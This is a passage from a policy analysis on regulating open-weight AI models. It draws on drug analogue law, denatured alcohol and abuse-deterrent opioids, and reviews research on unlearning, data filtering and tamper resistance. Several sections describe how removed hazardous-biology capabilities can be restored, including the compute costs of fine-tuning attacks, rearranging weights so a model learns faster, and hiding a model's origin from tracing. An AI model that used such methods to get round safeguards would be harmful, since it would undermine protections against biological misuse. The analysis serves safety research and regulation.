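Similar structure becomes descent, meaning that someone made M from R's weights. Similar effect becomes measured capability. The Act covers a drug whose effect is "substantially similar to or greater than" that of a listed drug, and a regulator could express this as a share of R's score above chance:

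(M's score − chance) ÷ (R's score − chance) ≥ s

The law would have to set a value for s. On the hazardous-biology test, where guessing gives 25%, Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% originally, 29.9% after unlearning and 61.6% after restoration. The unlearned version therefore kept 12% of the original's margin over chance, and the restored version had 93%. If a regulator had restricted the original and the law set s at 80%, the unlearned version would be legal and the restored one would not.

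For models, the equivalent of a drug's claimed effect is advertising, such as an uploader's description of a model as stripped of its safeguards. This equivalent fits less well. A dealer who compares a powder to cocaine is making a claim about its effect, but a model that never refuses may still contain no information about viruses. Advertising would be better evidence if the law counted only claims about the restricted capability.

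The human consumption requirement in drug analogue law has no exact counterpart for AI models. The closest is probably a requirement that the model be intended for other people to use for the restricted purpose. This would protect a laboratory that restores a capability in order to measure it and keeps the weights private.

A drug analogue law always compares a new substance with a listed one, but a similar law for AI may have no listed ancestor to compare a model with. A developer who uses unlearning alters the full model, so if the full model is restricted, the published version and every restored copy have a restricted ancestor. A developer who filters the training data trains a model from scratch, so the published model has no restricted ancestor. When researchers restored some of Evo 2's missing knowledge of human viruses, their model descended only from Evo 2, which was lawful. A test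 that looked for restricted ancestors would not cover it.

A family definition would solve this. The regulator could approve a model for release while restricting any descendant that scores above a set level on the dangerous capability. Like the fentanyl definition, this would cover modified versions before anyone made them. It would also require a test of what the modified version can do, which the fentanyl definition does not require.

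Such a test is necessary because a model's descent from another model is poor evidence of its capability. The experts in *Forbes* agreed that molecules with similar structures tend to have similar effects, so a structural test gives at least some indication of which drugs are dangerous. But a model's weights can stay almost the same through unlearning and restoration while its score collapses and recovers. Judges have allowed for something similar in chemistry, and *Galecki* quotes an earlier ruling that a difference of one or two atoms might change a drug so radically that the structures would not count as similar.

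### Can investigators trace a model's descent?

Uploaders often state which model they started from, but someone breaking the law can leave this out or lie. Investigators then have to identify the original model by examining the modified one.

Training normally begins with random weights, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they behave alike. A fine-tuned copy's weights stay close to its parent's. A statistical test can therefore estimate how likely it is that two models were trained independently. Casper and colleagues report that comparing two models this way takes little computing power, and that researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from the weights alone.

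Developers can also mark a model before releasing it. Some watermarks depend on the software that picks each word, and a user can switch that off. Others are built into the weights, as a faint pattern of noise or an unusual response to a particular input. Evaluations suggest that watermarks for identifying a model's output can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning, merging or storing the weights at lower precision.

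Mapping the ancestry of every model on a large platform would take millions of comparisons. An analogue law would need fewer, because a platform only has to compare new uploads with restricted models. Suppose it receives 2,000 models a day and the regulator has restricted 50. That makes

2,000 × 50 = 100,000 comparisons a day.

If the test wrongly reports a match once in every 1,000 comparisons, the platform will get about 100 false matches a day. The platform would need a second, more careful test before removing anything, and a court would need even better evidence.

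Existing methods for identifying a model's origin are weakest when someone has tried to hide it. For instance, a user can reorder a model's internal units, which rearranges the numbers in the file without changing the model's behaviour. Some tests allow for this, but Casper and colleagues conclude that researchers need more robust methods to deal with deliberate concealment.

### Four ways to make a similar model

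The easiest case is a fine-tuned copy, where someone downloads R, trains it a little further and uploads the result under a new name. Descent tests work best on these copies, and a capability test shows whether the copy is still dangerous. Together, the two tests closely match the Analogue Act's rule.

A merged model is harder. The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights, which usually works only if both came from the same base model. If B is the base, and R and a lawful model A each differ from it by small changes, then a merge with 30% of R is

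merged weights = B + 0.3 × (R's changes) + 0.7 × (A's changes)

Most of the result is B, which is also lawful, so a test that finds a family resemblance may be detecting B rather than R. The law could not rely on a percentage either, because nobody can say in general how much of R's capability remains when 30% of its changes are kept. Casper and colleagues report that tracing methods have mostly dealt with models with a single parent, and that researchers still need ways to measure how much each parent contributed. Measured capability is a better guide than resemblance or a percentage.

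In the third case, someone trains another model on R's answers to many questions, a process known as distillation. The new model may contain none of R's weights and may even have a different design, so a test that compares weights will not link it to R. Casper and colleagues say tracing models across different designs has been neglected, although they mention one recent method that may help because it does not need access to the weights.

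Legislators could widen "descent" to include training on another model's outputs. But people post AI-written text all over the internet, and developers train on web pages, so many models would descend slightly from R, including models whose developers never used it. The law could instead cover only developers who deliberately collected R's outputs on the restricted subject. That would be fairer, but proving it would usually depend on the developer's records or on witnesses.

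The last case is a model that another developer trained independently and that is as capable as R. It has no connection to R, so only a capability test covers it. Judges kept coffee out of the Analogue Act because its structure has nothing in common with a controlled drug. The same reasoning would exempt an independent model that is as dangerous as R. That exemption is harder to defend than coffee's, because the regulator restricted R for what it can do, not for how its developer made it.

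| How someone made the model | Descent from R's weights | Measured capability | Advertising | Descent plus either of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning R | Detects it reliably unless someone hides the origin | Covers it if the capability is present | Covers it if the uploader makes the claim | Covers most dangerous copies |
| Merging R with another model | Uncertain | Covers it if the capability survives | Covers it if the uploader makes the claim | Uncertain |
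| Training on R's outputs | Misses it, unless the law counts outputs | Covers it if the capability carries over | Covers it if the uploader makes the claim | Misses it |
| Independent training | Misses it | Covers it | Covers it if the developer makes the claim | Misses it |

A law copied from the Analogue Act would therefore mainly cover fine-tuning. That would be useful, since fine-tuning is the cheapest way to restore a capability. But developers could switch to distillation if only fine-tuning were illegal, just as the drug trade moved from one cannabinoid to the next as the government listed each one.

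A capability test covers all four cases, but experts would still dispute its results. The score depends on how the tester prompts or fine-tunes the model, so two competent teams can get different scores. The argument about poppers could also recur, because a model trained on filtered data may answer dangerous questions when it can read the relevant papers, and a court would have to decide whether that indirect ability counts. Casper and colleagues know of no direct comparison, on complex real tasks, of large models that haven't learned a subject but can look it up with models that have learned it. A regulator could reduce these disputes by publishing the exact test and the tools it allows. Chemists have not been able to specify an equally exact test for "substantially similar".

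### Where the tests would catch harmless work

A descent test on its own would cover every version of a restricted model, including one a safety team had altered to remove the danger, a hospital's version for summarising records, and a copy researchers had made to study how the model works. Scientists had the same difficulty with the fentanyl definition, which covers molecules because of their shape, whether or not they are harmful.

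A capability test would not cover those models, but it could cover tools that scientists need. A model that helps a laboratory predict how a virus will evolve may score highly on the same questions as one that helps an attacker. The same problem arises in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. Parliament exempted coffee and medicines by name, and a regulator could license particular institutions to use restricted models. It could not sensibly do this for every general-purpose model that is good at biology, so the threshold would have to be high.

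Advertising is the easiest test to apply, since an official only has to read the description. Used alone, it would punish someone for boasting about a model that can do nothing dangerous, just as a drug law with only this test would punish someone for selling powdered sugar as a drug. It could also catch researchers who accurately describe a model as having lost its safeguards so that others can study it. Advertising is more useful as evidence of what an uploader knew.

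### What would someone who shares a model have to know?

The Supreme Court's reasoning in *McFadden* would suit an AI law quite well. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant knew the model was restricted, or knew the facts that made it so, such as its origin and capabilities.

A knowledge requirement would protect people who restore a capability by accident. Training on harmless text can be enough to undo unlearning, so a company could bring back dangerous knowledge while adapting a model to its own documents. A company that never tested for that knowledge and had no reason to expect it would lack the required state of mind. Without this requirement, ordinary fine-tuning would be legally risky, which would probably drive careful users away from open-weight models first.

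Merged models raise the problem that Roberts saw with obscure drugs. An uploader may know a model's exact name but not that it derives from a restricted model, because several people merged and renamed it along the way. Knowing the name should therefore be treated as weak evidence that the uploader knew about the restriction. A public register of restricted models, with a free tool for comparing weights, would give people a fair chance to find out. The *Galecki* defendants complained that they had no such chance, because the government does not publish which unlisted drugs it considers analogues.

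Such a register would also make ignorance harder to fake. Prosecutors could cite as evidence that an uploader had deleted a model's stated origin, advertised it in coded terms or published a slightly different version each time a platform removed the last one. Someone who strongly suspected that a model was restricted and deliberately avoided checking could be guilty too. Failing to run an expensive capability test should not be enough by itself to establish guilt, because most people who share models have neither the skill nor the computing power to run one. A platform cannot know the contents of every upload, but it knows the relevant facts about a model once a regulator or researcher has sent it a credible test result.

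## What happened when regulators required products to resist tampering?

Prosecutors can use an analogue law only after someone has made or sold a substitute for a controlled product. Regulators have also tried to act earlier, by requiring or encouraging manufacturers to make lawful products hard to misuse. They first did this on a large scale with industrial alcohol, and much later with opioid pills and cold tablets. These measures often reduced misuse of the products themselves, but some people defeated the protections and others switched to something more dangerous.

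### Undrinkable alcohol

Factories use ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, as a solvent, a fuel and a raw material. The standard US tax on spirits is $13.50 per proof gallon (a gallon that is half alcohol), or $27 per gallon of pure ethanol. Industrial users can avoid the tax if a distiller first denatures the alcohol by adding substances that make it unfit to drink. The government loses tax revenue if someone can cheaply remove those substances and sell the result as liquor.

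The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB) recognises two grades of denatured alcohol. According to TTB's *Reclassification of Specially Denatured Spirits and Completely Denatured Alcohol Formulas* (2016), completely denatured alcohol tastes worse than specially denatured alcohol, and drinkable alcohol is harder to separate from it. Its users therefore face fewer regulatory requirements. Specially denatured alcohol exists because the harshest additives would ruin products such as perfume.

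| | Completely denatured | Specially denatured |
|---|---|---|
| Permit to trade in it or use it | No | Yes |
| Allowed uses | Almost any, except products that people swallow | Only those listed for the formula |
| Approval of products made with it | Generally none | Individual approval, unless a published general formula covers the product |
| Records | Only when officials ask for them | Always, and users also report every year |
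| Permit to recover the alcohol | Yes, if any original additive is missing afterwards | Yes |

The bureau can move a formula from one grade to the other. In 2016, it reclassified two specially denatured formulas as completely denatured because separating the alcohol from the additives would be very difficult. It also let manufacturers use 15 other formulas in many products without individual approval. eCFR's *Distribution and Use of Denatured Alcohol and Rum* requires these manufacturers to add enough other ingredients that nobody can reclaim the alcohol for drinking.

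These rules count alcohol as fit to drink if a normal person could drink it as it is or after merely diluting it with water. Officials look at the composition and ignore the price, label and advertising, whereas courts in analogue cases rely heavily on marketing. Recovering the alcohol without authorisation is a crime in itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalty and forfeiture for unlawful use, recovery, or concealment*, an offender faces up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and forfeits the premises.

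### How bootleggers reversed the process

Prohibition, the national ban on alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933, made it very profitable to turn industrial alcohol into liquor. Bootleggers stole industrial alcohol and hired chemists to remove the additives. In 1926, the government switched to a more toxic formula, according to the Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States*. The History News Network reports that the Treasury wanted the product to contain as much as 10% methanol, a poisonous alcohol.

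People kept drinking denatured alcohol despite the poison in it. *Americans knew their booze was poisoned—and drank it anyway* (Ravenna, 2025) reports that 60 people were in New York's Bellevue Hospital on Christmas Eve 1926 after drinking tainted liquor. Eight died by Christmas, and the toll soon reached 23. According to *Poison Alcohol* (Taranaki Daily News, 1927), the head of federal prohibition enforcement said it was safe to assume that most of the holiday deaths came from denatured alcohol that bootleggers wrongly thought they had made safe.

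Nobody knows exactly how many people the policy killed. Ravenna reports more than 10,000 deaths from tainted alcohol by the end of Prohibition. Time magazine attributed only 10 of New York City's 759 alcoholism deaths in one year, apparently 1926, to methanol. The city's health department counted about 700 deaths from poisonous liquor in 1927, according to a news report quoted in US Deadly Events' *1926*. These counts differ so much partly because they cover different causes of death. Methanol was only one of several additives, and illicit liquor could also contain poisons unrelated to denaturing.

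Denaturing did not keep industrial alcohol out of the liquor trade. *Enforcement*, a chapter of the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931), is the fullest official account. The commissioners accepted that a skilled chemist with easily available resources could recover alcohol from almost any mixture. Most of the diverted alcohol was specially denatured alcohol, whose additives are easier to remove. The government's Director of Prohibition estimated that 9 million proof gallons of industrial alcohol were diverted in the year to June 1930, though the commissioners considered all such estimates conjectural.

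Diversion had still fallen since its peak in 1926. The commissioners partly credited a better permit system, but they also noted that illicit distillers had found cheaper ways to make liquor from scratch. With this good substitute, bootleggers needed less industrial alcohol.

Regulators also set a rule for Jamaica ginger, a patent medicine containing up to 95% alcohol. Versions sold without a prescription had to contain a large amount of bitter ginger extract, so that people would not drink them for pleasure. To appear to comply, some manufacturers replaced the extract with an industrial plasticiser that looked similar and escaped detection but was a nerve poison. Ravenna cites estimates that it affected 50,000 to 100,000 people, many of whom were left paralysed or with a permanent limp.

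### Testing opioids that deter abuse

Opioid painkillers are harder to protect than industrial alcohol, because the drug still has to work when a patient swallows it. Manufacturers have designed pills that are difficult to crush or dissolve, and others that release a drug to block the opioid if someone tampers with them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such products abuse-deterrent if studies show that they meaningfully reduce abuse, even if they don't prevent it. When the FDA published its guidance for manufacturers, *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), no design had yet succeeded against the most common form of abuse, swallowing several intact pills.

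The FDA's guidance on opioids does not make abuse deterrence a condition of approval, according to RAPS's *FDA Finalizes Approach to Abuse-Deterrent Opioids*. But a manufacturer that wants to describe the benefit on the label, which can help sales, has to carry out up to four categories of study.

Category 1 testing takes place in the laboratory. Testers try to defeat the product, starting with simple methods and moving to more sophisticated ones until they succeed or run out of realistic methods. They record how much effort it took. The agency suggests that manufacturers also ask people who abuse opioids how they would defeat the product.

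Category 2 consists of pharmacokinetic studies, which measure how much of the drug enters the bloodstream and how fast. Researchers compare the intact product with one that has been tampered with. If tampering barely changes the result, some later studies may be unnecessary.

In Category 3, volunteers who have used opioids recreationally try the manipulated product, an ordinary opioid and a placebo without knowing which is which. They rate how much they like each one from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. The ordinary opioid must beat the placebo by at least 15 points, or the study cannot show much about deterrence. For each volunteer, the researchers can then calculate

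reduction in liking = (ordinary opioid's score − deterrent product's score) ÷ (ordinary opioid's score − 50)

If someone rates the ordinary opioid 80 and the deterrent product 65, the reduction is (80 − 65) ÷ (80 − 50), or 50%. The FDA advises against replacing the neutral score of 50 in this formula with the person's rating of the placebo. If that rating were 60, the calculated reduction would rise to 75%, even though the deterrent product was no less appealing.

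Category 4 studies begin after the product goes on sale. Researchers look for changes in abuse, addiction, overdose and death, and compare the product with other opioids to separate its effect from wider trends. The agency requires these studies for every opioid whose label claims abuse deterrence.

The guidance gives sample wording for different combinations of evidence:

| Evidence | What the label can claim | What it must also acknowledge |
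|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | The product's properties should deter injection | People can still abuse it by mouth or by snorting |
| Categories 1 and 2 | They should deter injection, snorting and some abuse by mouth | People can still swallow intact pills to abuse it |
| Categories 2 and 3, for a pill with a blocking drug | They should deter abuse by all three routes | Abuse by all three routes is still possible |
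| Category 4, with earlier studies | The product has reduced abuse in the community | Some abuse is still possible |

The first three claims are predictions, and the label must include a statement that laboratory and clinical results may not fully predict what happens after sale. The agency compares each new product with those already on the market rather than with a fixed standard, so one that resists tampering less well than an approved product may not qualify for a claim. The agency can also require a new label if people learn to defeat a product's tamper resistance or switch to a more dangerous way of taking it.

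### OxyContin and the shift to heroin

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who broke the original pill's slow-release mechanism got the whole dose at once. In 2010, its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced a pill that was hard to crush or dissolve, and that August it stopped shipping the original to pharmacies. Purdue was the only legal producer, so no competitor could keep supplying the original.

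In a national household survey, the share of people who reported misusing OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. But heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people over the same period, after changing little for a decade.

Many other things changed around 2010, including state prescribing rules, so the national figures alone do not show that the new pill caused the rise. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states instead. Before the change, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Their basic model was

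heroin death rate = state effect + year effect + δ × earlier OxyContin misuse rate + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected the whole country. The researchers estimated a separate δ for each year to see whether high-misuse states had started to diverge from the rest.

Heroin deaths began rising faster in states with high OxyContin misuse only after 2010, when the drug was made harder to tamper with, and the gap kept growing. By 2013, a state with 1 percentage point more OxyContin misuse before the change had 2.2 to 3.6 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 people, depending on what else the researchers took into account. Earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise once OxyContin misuse was included, which makes it less likely that broader opioid policies were responsible. The researchers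 found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

A smaller survey supports the idea that people switched. In research by Cicero and Ellis, which Alpert and colleagues cite, 33% of 153 OxyContin users said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that group, or about 23% of everyone surveyed, had moved to heroin. The participants were in treatment for drug problems, so they may not represent all users.

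### How much of the heroin epidemic did the new pill cause?

Alpert and colleagues estimate that the reformulation may account for as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This figure is less certain than the difference between states, because to reach a national total they had to extend the pattern to a place with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed. Their wording also became stronger. A 2017 draft attributed "a substantial share" of the increase to the new pill, while the published version called the epidemic "largely due" to it.

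A review by Compton and colleagues argued that the reformulation was not the main cause, because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert and her co-authors accept that deaths rose slightly from 2007, but reply that this does not explain the sudden acceleration in 2010. Their reply is persuasive on the timing, but other causes, such as a growing supply of heroin, may still have made the rise larger.

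The long-term effect could be better or worse than what these figures measure. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new pill might prevent some people from ever starting to misuse opioids, a benefit that would take years to appear. But Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that over a longer period the change led illicit drug markets to grow and evolve.

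Evans, Lieber and Power, in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, also argue that when other drugs are readily available, people can easily undo the benefits of reformulating a drug to deter abuse. They report that five states had passed laws requiring insurers to cover abuse-deterrent opioids, and that legislators in 15 more had proposed similar laws. Those laws encouraged doctors and patients to use the safer pills but did not address heroin.

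### Opana ER and the shift to injection

People can also keep using the same drug but take it in a more dangerous way. Opana ER was a slow-release form of oxymorphone, another strong opioid. In 2012, its manufacturer, Endo, replaced it with a version meant to resist crushing, mainly to stop people from snorting it. The FDA approved the new pill but refused to let Endo describe it as abuse-deterrent, because the evidence was too weak.

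After Opana ER was reformulated to resist tampering, people who abused it snorted it less and injected it more. Injection is especially dangerous when people share needles. An HIV outbreak in Scott County, Indiana, infected more than 180 people in 2014 and 2015, most of whom had injected the drug. The new pill was not the only cause, since Indiana did not allow needle exchanges when the outbreak began. Doctors also linked injection of the new pill to a serious blood disorder.

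In June 2017, the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the opioid Opana ER, the first time the agency had sought to remove an opioid from sale because of the consequences of abuse. Endo agreed the following month. The FDA had warned in guidance two years earlier that a pill designed to prevent snorting might lead people to inject it. But Opana ER was already on sale by then, and only studies of actual use showed how serious the shift from snorting to injecting was.

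### Cold tablets that yield less methamphetamine

Makers of pseudoephedrine tried a similar approach. Nexafed, a tablet that Acura Pharmaceuticals launched in late 2012, relieves a blocked nose but makes it harder to extract the pseudoephedrine or convert it into methamphetamine. A rival product, Zephrex-D, soon followed. Some pharmacy chains in West Virginia replaced ordinary single-ingredient tablets with these products.

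Neither product gained a general exemption from the federal sales limits. The law allows an exemption only if a product cannot be used to make methamphetamine illicitly. Nexafed did not meet that standard in Acura's own tests, where a common illicit method still produced about half as much methamphetamine from it as from ordinary tablets. The rule for exempt chemical mixtures is looser, since it covers products that cannot "easily" be used to make drugs.

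The stricter rule makes sense because the sales limit and the tablet's design work together. If a tablet yields half as much methamphetamine, a buyer at the monthly limit can make only half as much. Without the limit, the buyer could compensate by buying twice as many packets. Exempting the new tablets from the limit would therefore have cancelled much of the benefit of their design.

### What regulators of open-weight models could borrow

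A regulator could let developers make different claims for different levels of evidence, as the FDA does, instead of declaring a model safe or unsafe. Each claim would name the capability, the kind of attacker and the testers' budget. For example, a developer might state on a label that a skilled team spent $10,000 trying to restore a model's knowledge of virology and recovered less than a tenth of it, but that more money or better methods could still restore it.

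Such a label would depend heavily on the choice of test. The FDA's formula works for models if the score for guessing replaces the neutral score of 50. By that measure, unlearning reduced Zephyr-7B's hazardous-biology knowledge by 88%, but the reduction shrank to 7% after the model was trained on the ten harmless examples. A label based on the 88% figure would mislead anyone deciding whether to allow the release.

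The testers therefore have to be good at breaking safeguards. The FDA's Category 1 laboratory studies are a useful model because the testers keep trying until they defeat the product. Developers, like drug companies, have a reason to stop early, so a regulator should have outside teams repeat the tests. The FDA keeps the laboratory details on drug labels general to avoid giving abusers instructions. A regulator could likewise publish the cost of restoring a capability but keep the exact training settings confidential.

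The rules for denatured alcohol suggest a way to reward developers for better protection. A developer who showed that a capability was very hard to restore could have fewer reporting duties than one whose safeguard could be undone by training on a few examples. The regulator would need the power to reimpose the stricter duties if attackers found an easier method.

It would also need to keep monitoring models after release, because even a careful test predicts only part of what users will do. Researchers could regularly test popular derivative models and compare them with derivatives of similar models that lack the safeguard, to see whether the safeguard or a wider trend explained any change they found. These comparisons would still miss private copies.

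If fewer people removed the safeguard from one model, that would not prove that misuse had fallen, because users might have switched to another open-weight model without the safeguard. Unlike OxyContin users who turned to heroin, they would not need to find a dealer. A regulator should therefore track the dangerous capability across all widely available models. Applying the same standard to every comparable release would achieve more than demanding very strong protection from a single developer.

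Some people have good reasons to use the unprotected version. The FDA wanted opioids without tamper resistance to stay available for patients who cannot swallow pills, such as some people in hospice care. Industries that cannot use completely denatured alcohol can get a permit for less heavily denatured alcohol. Licences could similarly give vaccine researchers access to restricted models.

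## Can a developer make a removed capability costly to restore, and prove it?

A developer who wants to state a restoration cost on a label needs a safeguard that raises the cost and a test that measures it reliably. Safeguards have improved more than tests. Several methods that act during pretraining last longer than unlearning applied afterwards, at least in small models. But withstanding every attack the testers tried doesn't show how a model would fare against others. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous enough.

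### Training against simulated attacks

One early approach was to rehearse the attack before release. In TAR, a method from Tamirisa and colleagues, software copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on the dangerous subject as an attacker would, and measures how much it has learned. It then adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would teach the next copy less. In simplified form, the developer minimises

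loss on ordinary text + λ × average dangerous ability after a simulated attack

where λ sets the balance between keeping the model useful and making it resistant.

This takes a lot of computation because each adjustment requires a short fine-tuning run. If a simulated attack lasts 50 steps, one protective adjustment takes more computation than 50 ordinary ones. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it was computationally demanding and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged models' fluency and other abilities. They used latent adversarial training, a related method that needs less computation because it disturbs the model's internal activity for a few steps instead of fine-tuning a whole copy.

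The developer also has to guess how an attacker will try to restore the capability. Casper and colleagues note that each of these methods trains against a narrow class of attacks. They suggest that training against a wider variety might give more general protection, but that further training may never deeply remove some knowledge from a model that has already learned it.

### Filtering the training data

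Data filtering avoids that difficulty by keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues could isolate its effect unusually well because they trained all their models from scratch, with and without filtering. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

They also corrected a flaw in the standard biology test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, nearly twice the score expected from random guessing. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. On a harder version with 1,076 questions, which did not present the choices side by side, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

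They then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats, passing through them twice. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. Well-meaning users are therefore unlikely to restore a filtered capability by accident.

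The attack was large by the standards of earlier studies but small in absolute terms. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, it took

6 × 6,900,000,000 × 300,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An H100, a common data-centre chip, would need about nine hours for this if it sustained 400 trillion operations a second. Real runs are less efficient. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two newer chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. They acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

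O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. They suggest that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The hazardous-knowledge test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. However, nobody has established how much a cheaper collection would weaken the attack. An attacker might do nearly as well with a rough selection of published papers, and later attackers could reuse someone else's collection.

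### What filtering leaves open

A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely stopped the models from using the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt containing the abstract.

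This matters less if the user could have read the abstract than if the model can search thousands of papers and combine them for someone who wouldn't know where to look. A test that gives the model no documents would miss that second use.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering a whole field of science or engineering out of the training data can give durable protection, while filtering out toxic text or a narrow scientific topic does not. One likely reason is that a model needs precise facts to answer virology questions but very few to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. The effect of filtering is less clear in subjects such as cybersecurity, where harmful and useful skills overlap heavily.

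Results also vary between developers. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering OpenAI tested for gpt-oss was ineffective, and developers rarely publish enough detail about what they removed for outsiders to tell why one attempt succeeded and another failed.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen filtering by training the model on biology documents that another AI model had rewritten with errors. This failed, and often raised the model's score on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the documents taught it enough about the subject to guess better.

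### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A filter applied to hundreds of millions of documents will miss some dangerous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents Selective Gradient Masking, a method that tolerates such mistakes. The developer reserves some of the model's weights for the unwanted subject. Training on text labelled as dangerous changes only those weights, and the developer deletes them before release.

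Information from unlabelled dangerous text can still reach the other weights, but very little did in a small experiment with artificial bilingual data. When the researchers removed biology from models trained on Wikipedia, the method preserved more useful knowledge than filtering did for the same amount of forgetting. It also withstood hostile fine-tuning better than unlearning after training did.

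The method makes pretraining less efficient, and the developer has to choose the subject before training begins. But the developer could then keep the complete model on its own servers for approved researchers and publish only the reduced one.

### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi combine filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. Gradient ascent tends to damage a finished model, but here the ordinary training between these steps repaired much of the damage.

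To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
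| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

The advantage grew with model size, while RMU, the standard unlearning method, added little at any size. The largest suppressed model was only slightly worse than an unfiltered one at predicting general text. It lost more on biology, the subject closest to medicine, though filtering alone accounted for most of that loss.

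Even after a twentyfold increase, restoring the capability takes little compute. Fine-tuning the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or around half a minute on the chip in the earlier example. Every model eventually caught up with the unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi describe these budgets as small in absolute terms and do not claim that the trend will continue in larger models or in dangerous subjects. They also pretrained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between pretraining runs.

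Their filtered models caught up after about 100,000 tokens, whereas those of O'Brien and colleagues withstood 300 million. Much of the gap is probably because the two studies measured recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but to answer questions about particular viruses it has to learn facts. The models also differed in size and subject. A claim that a model "resists 300 million tokens" therefore means little without the test used to measure recovery.

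Another recent method tries to make a finished model slow to learn a subject it may never have known. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject to find which internal units change most. They then push those units in the original model into a range where they barely respond to training. The method resisted fine-tuning better than the unlearning methods they compared it with. Like TAR, it aims to slow future learning, so a tester has to check whether an attacker can speed that learning up again.

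### Missing information does not guarantee slow recovery

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues showed in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) that even if information is not in a model's weights, it doesn't follow that an attacker needs many training steps to put it there. The case for filtering seems to rest on that inference.

Their reasoning is easiest to see in a model with only two weights, a and b, that turns an input x into

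output = a × b × x

Suppose a model multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b, and the correct output is x itself, so a × b must equal 1. If a is 0 and b is 1, the output is always zero and the model holds no information about the task. Yet one large enough training step changes a to 1, which makes every output correct. If both weights are 0, the output is also always zero, so nobody could distinguish this second model from the first by its outputs. But ordinary training never changes the second model's weights, because adjusting one has no effect while the other is zero.

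Large models have a similar property. The same behaviour can correspond to many different arrangements of the weights, and some arrangements learn faster than others. An attacker who can cheaply switch between them will choose a fast one. A guarantee based only on the information in the model must therefore satisfy

guaranteed number of steps ≤ steps needed by the fastest arrangement an attacker can reach

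and that number may be as low as one.

Rosati and colleagues then tested the models that O'Brien and colleagues had published. They rearranged each model's weights in one quick pass over part of the file, which required no data or training and left its outputs the same. They then fine-tuned each version on 1,172 hazardous-biology questions and tested it on 100 others.

| Model | Arrangement of the weights | Score on the training questions | Score on the other questions |
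|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As published | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | Rearranged to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | As published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Rearranged to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

As published, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. After the change, it matched the published unfiltered model on the training questions and closed more than half the gap on the others. The opposite change made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the published filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the dangerous material. In a separate experiment on a very small model after unlearning, a similar change cut recovery from 280 steps to 25, but this result comes from a single run.

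The mathematical result is solid, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the introduction's claim that the earlier evidence of resistance was an artefact of how the weights were arranged. The later discussion more accurately limits the finding to these runs and this budget. The attack lasted 293 steps, not 10,000, and used test questions instead of scientific papers. With only 100 held-out questions and three runs per version, differences of a few percentage points mean little. The questions also came from the full test, on which choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so some of the improvement could reflect better guessing.

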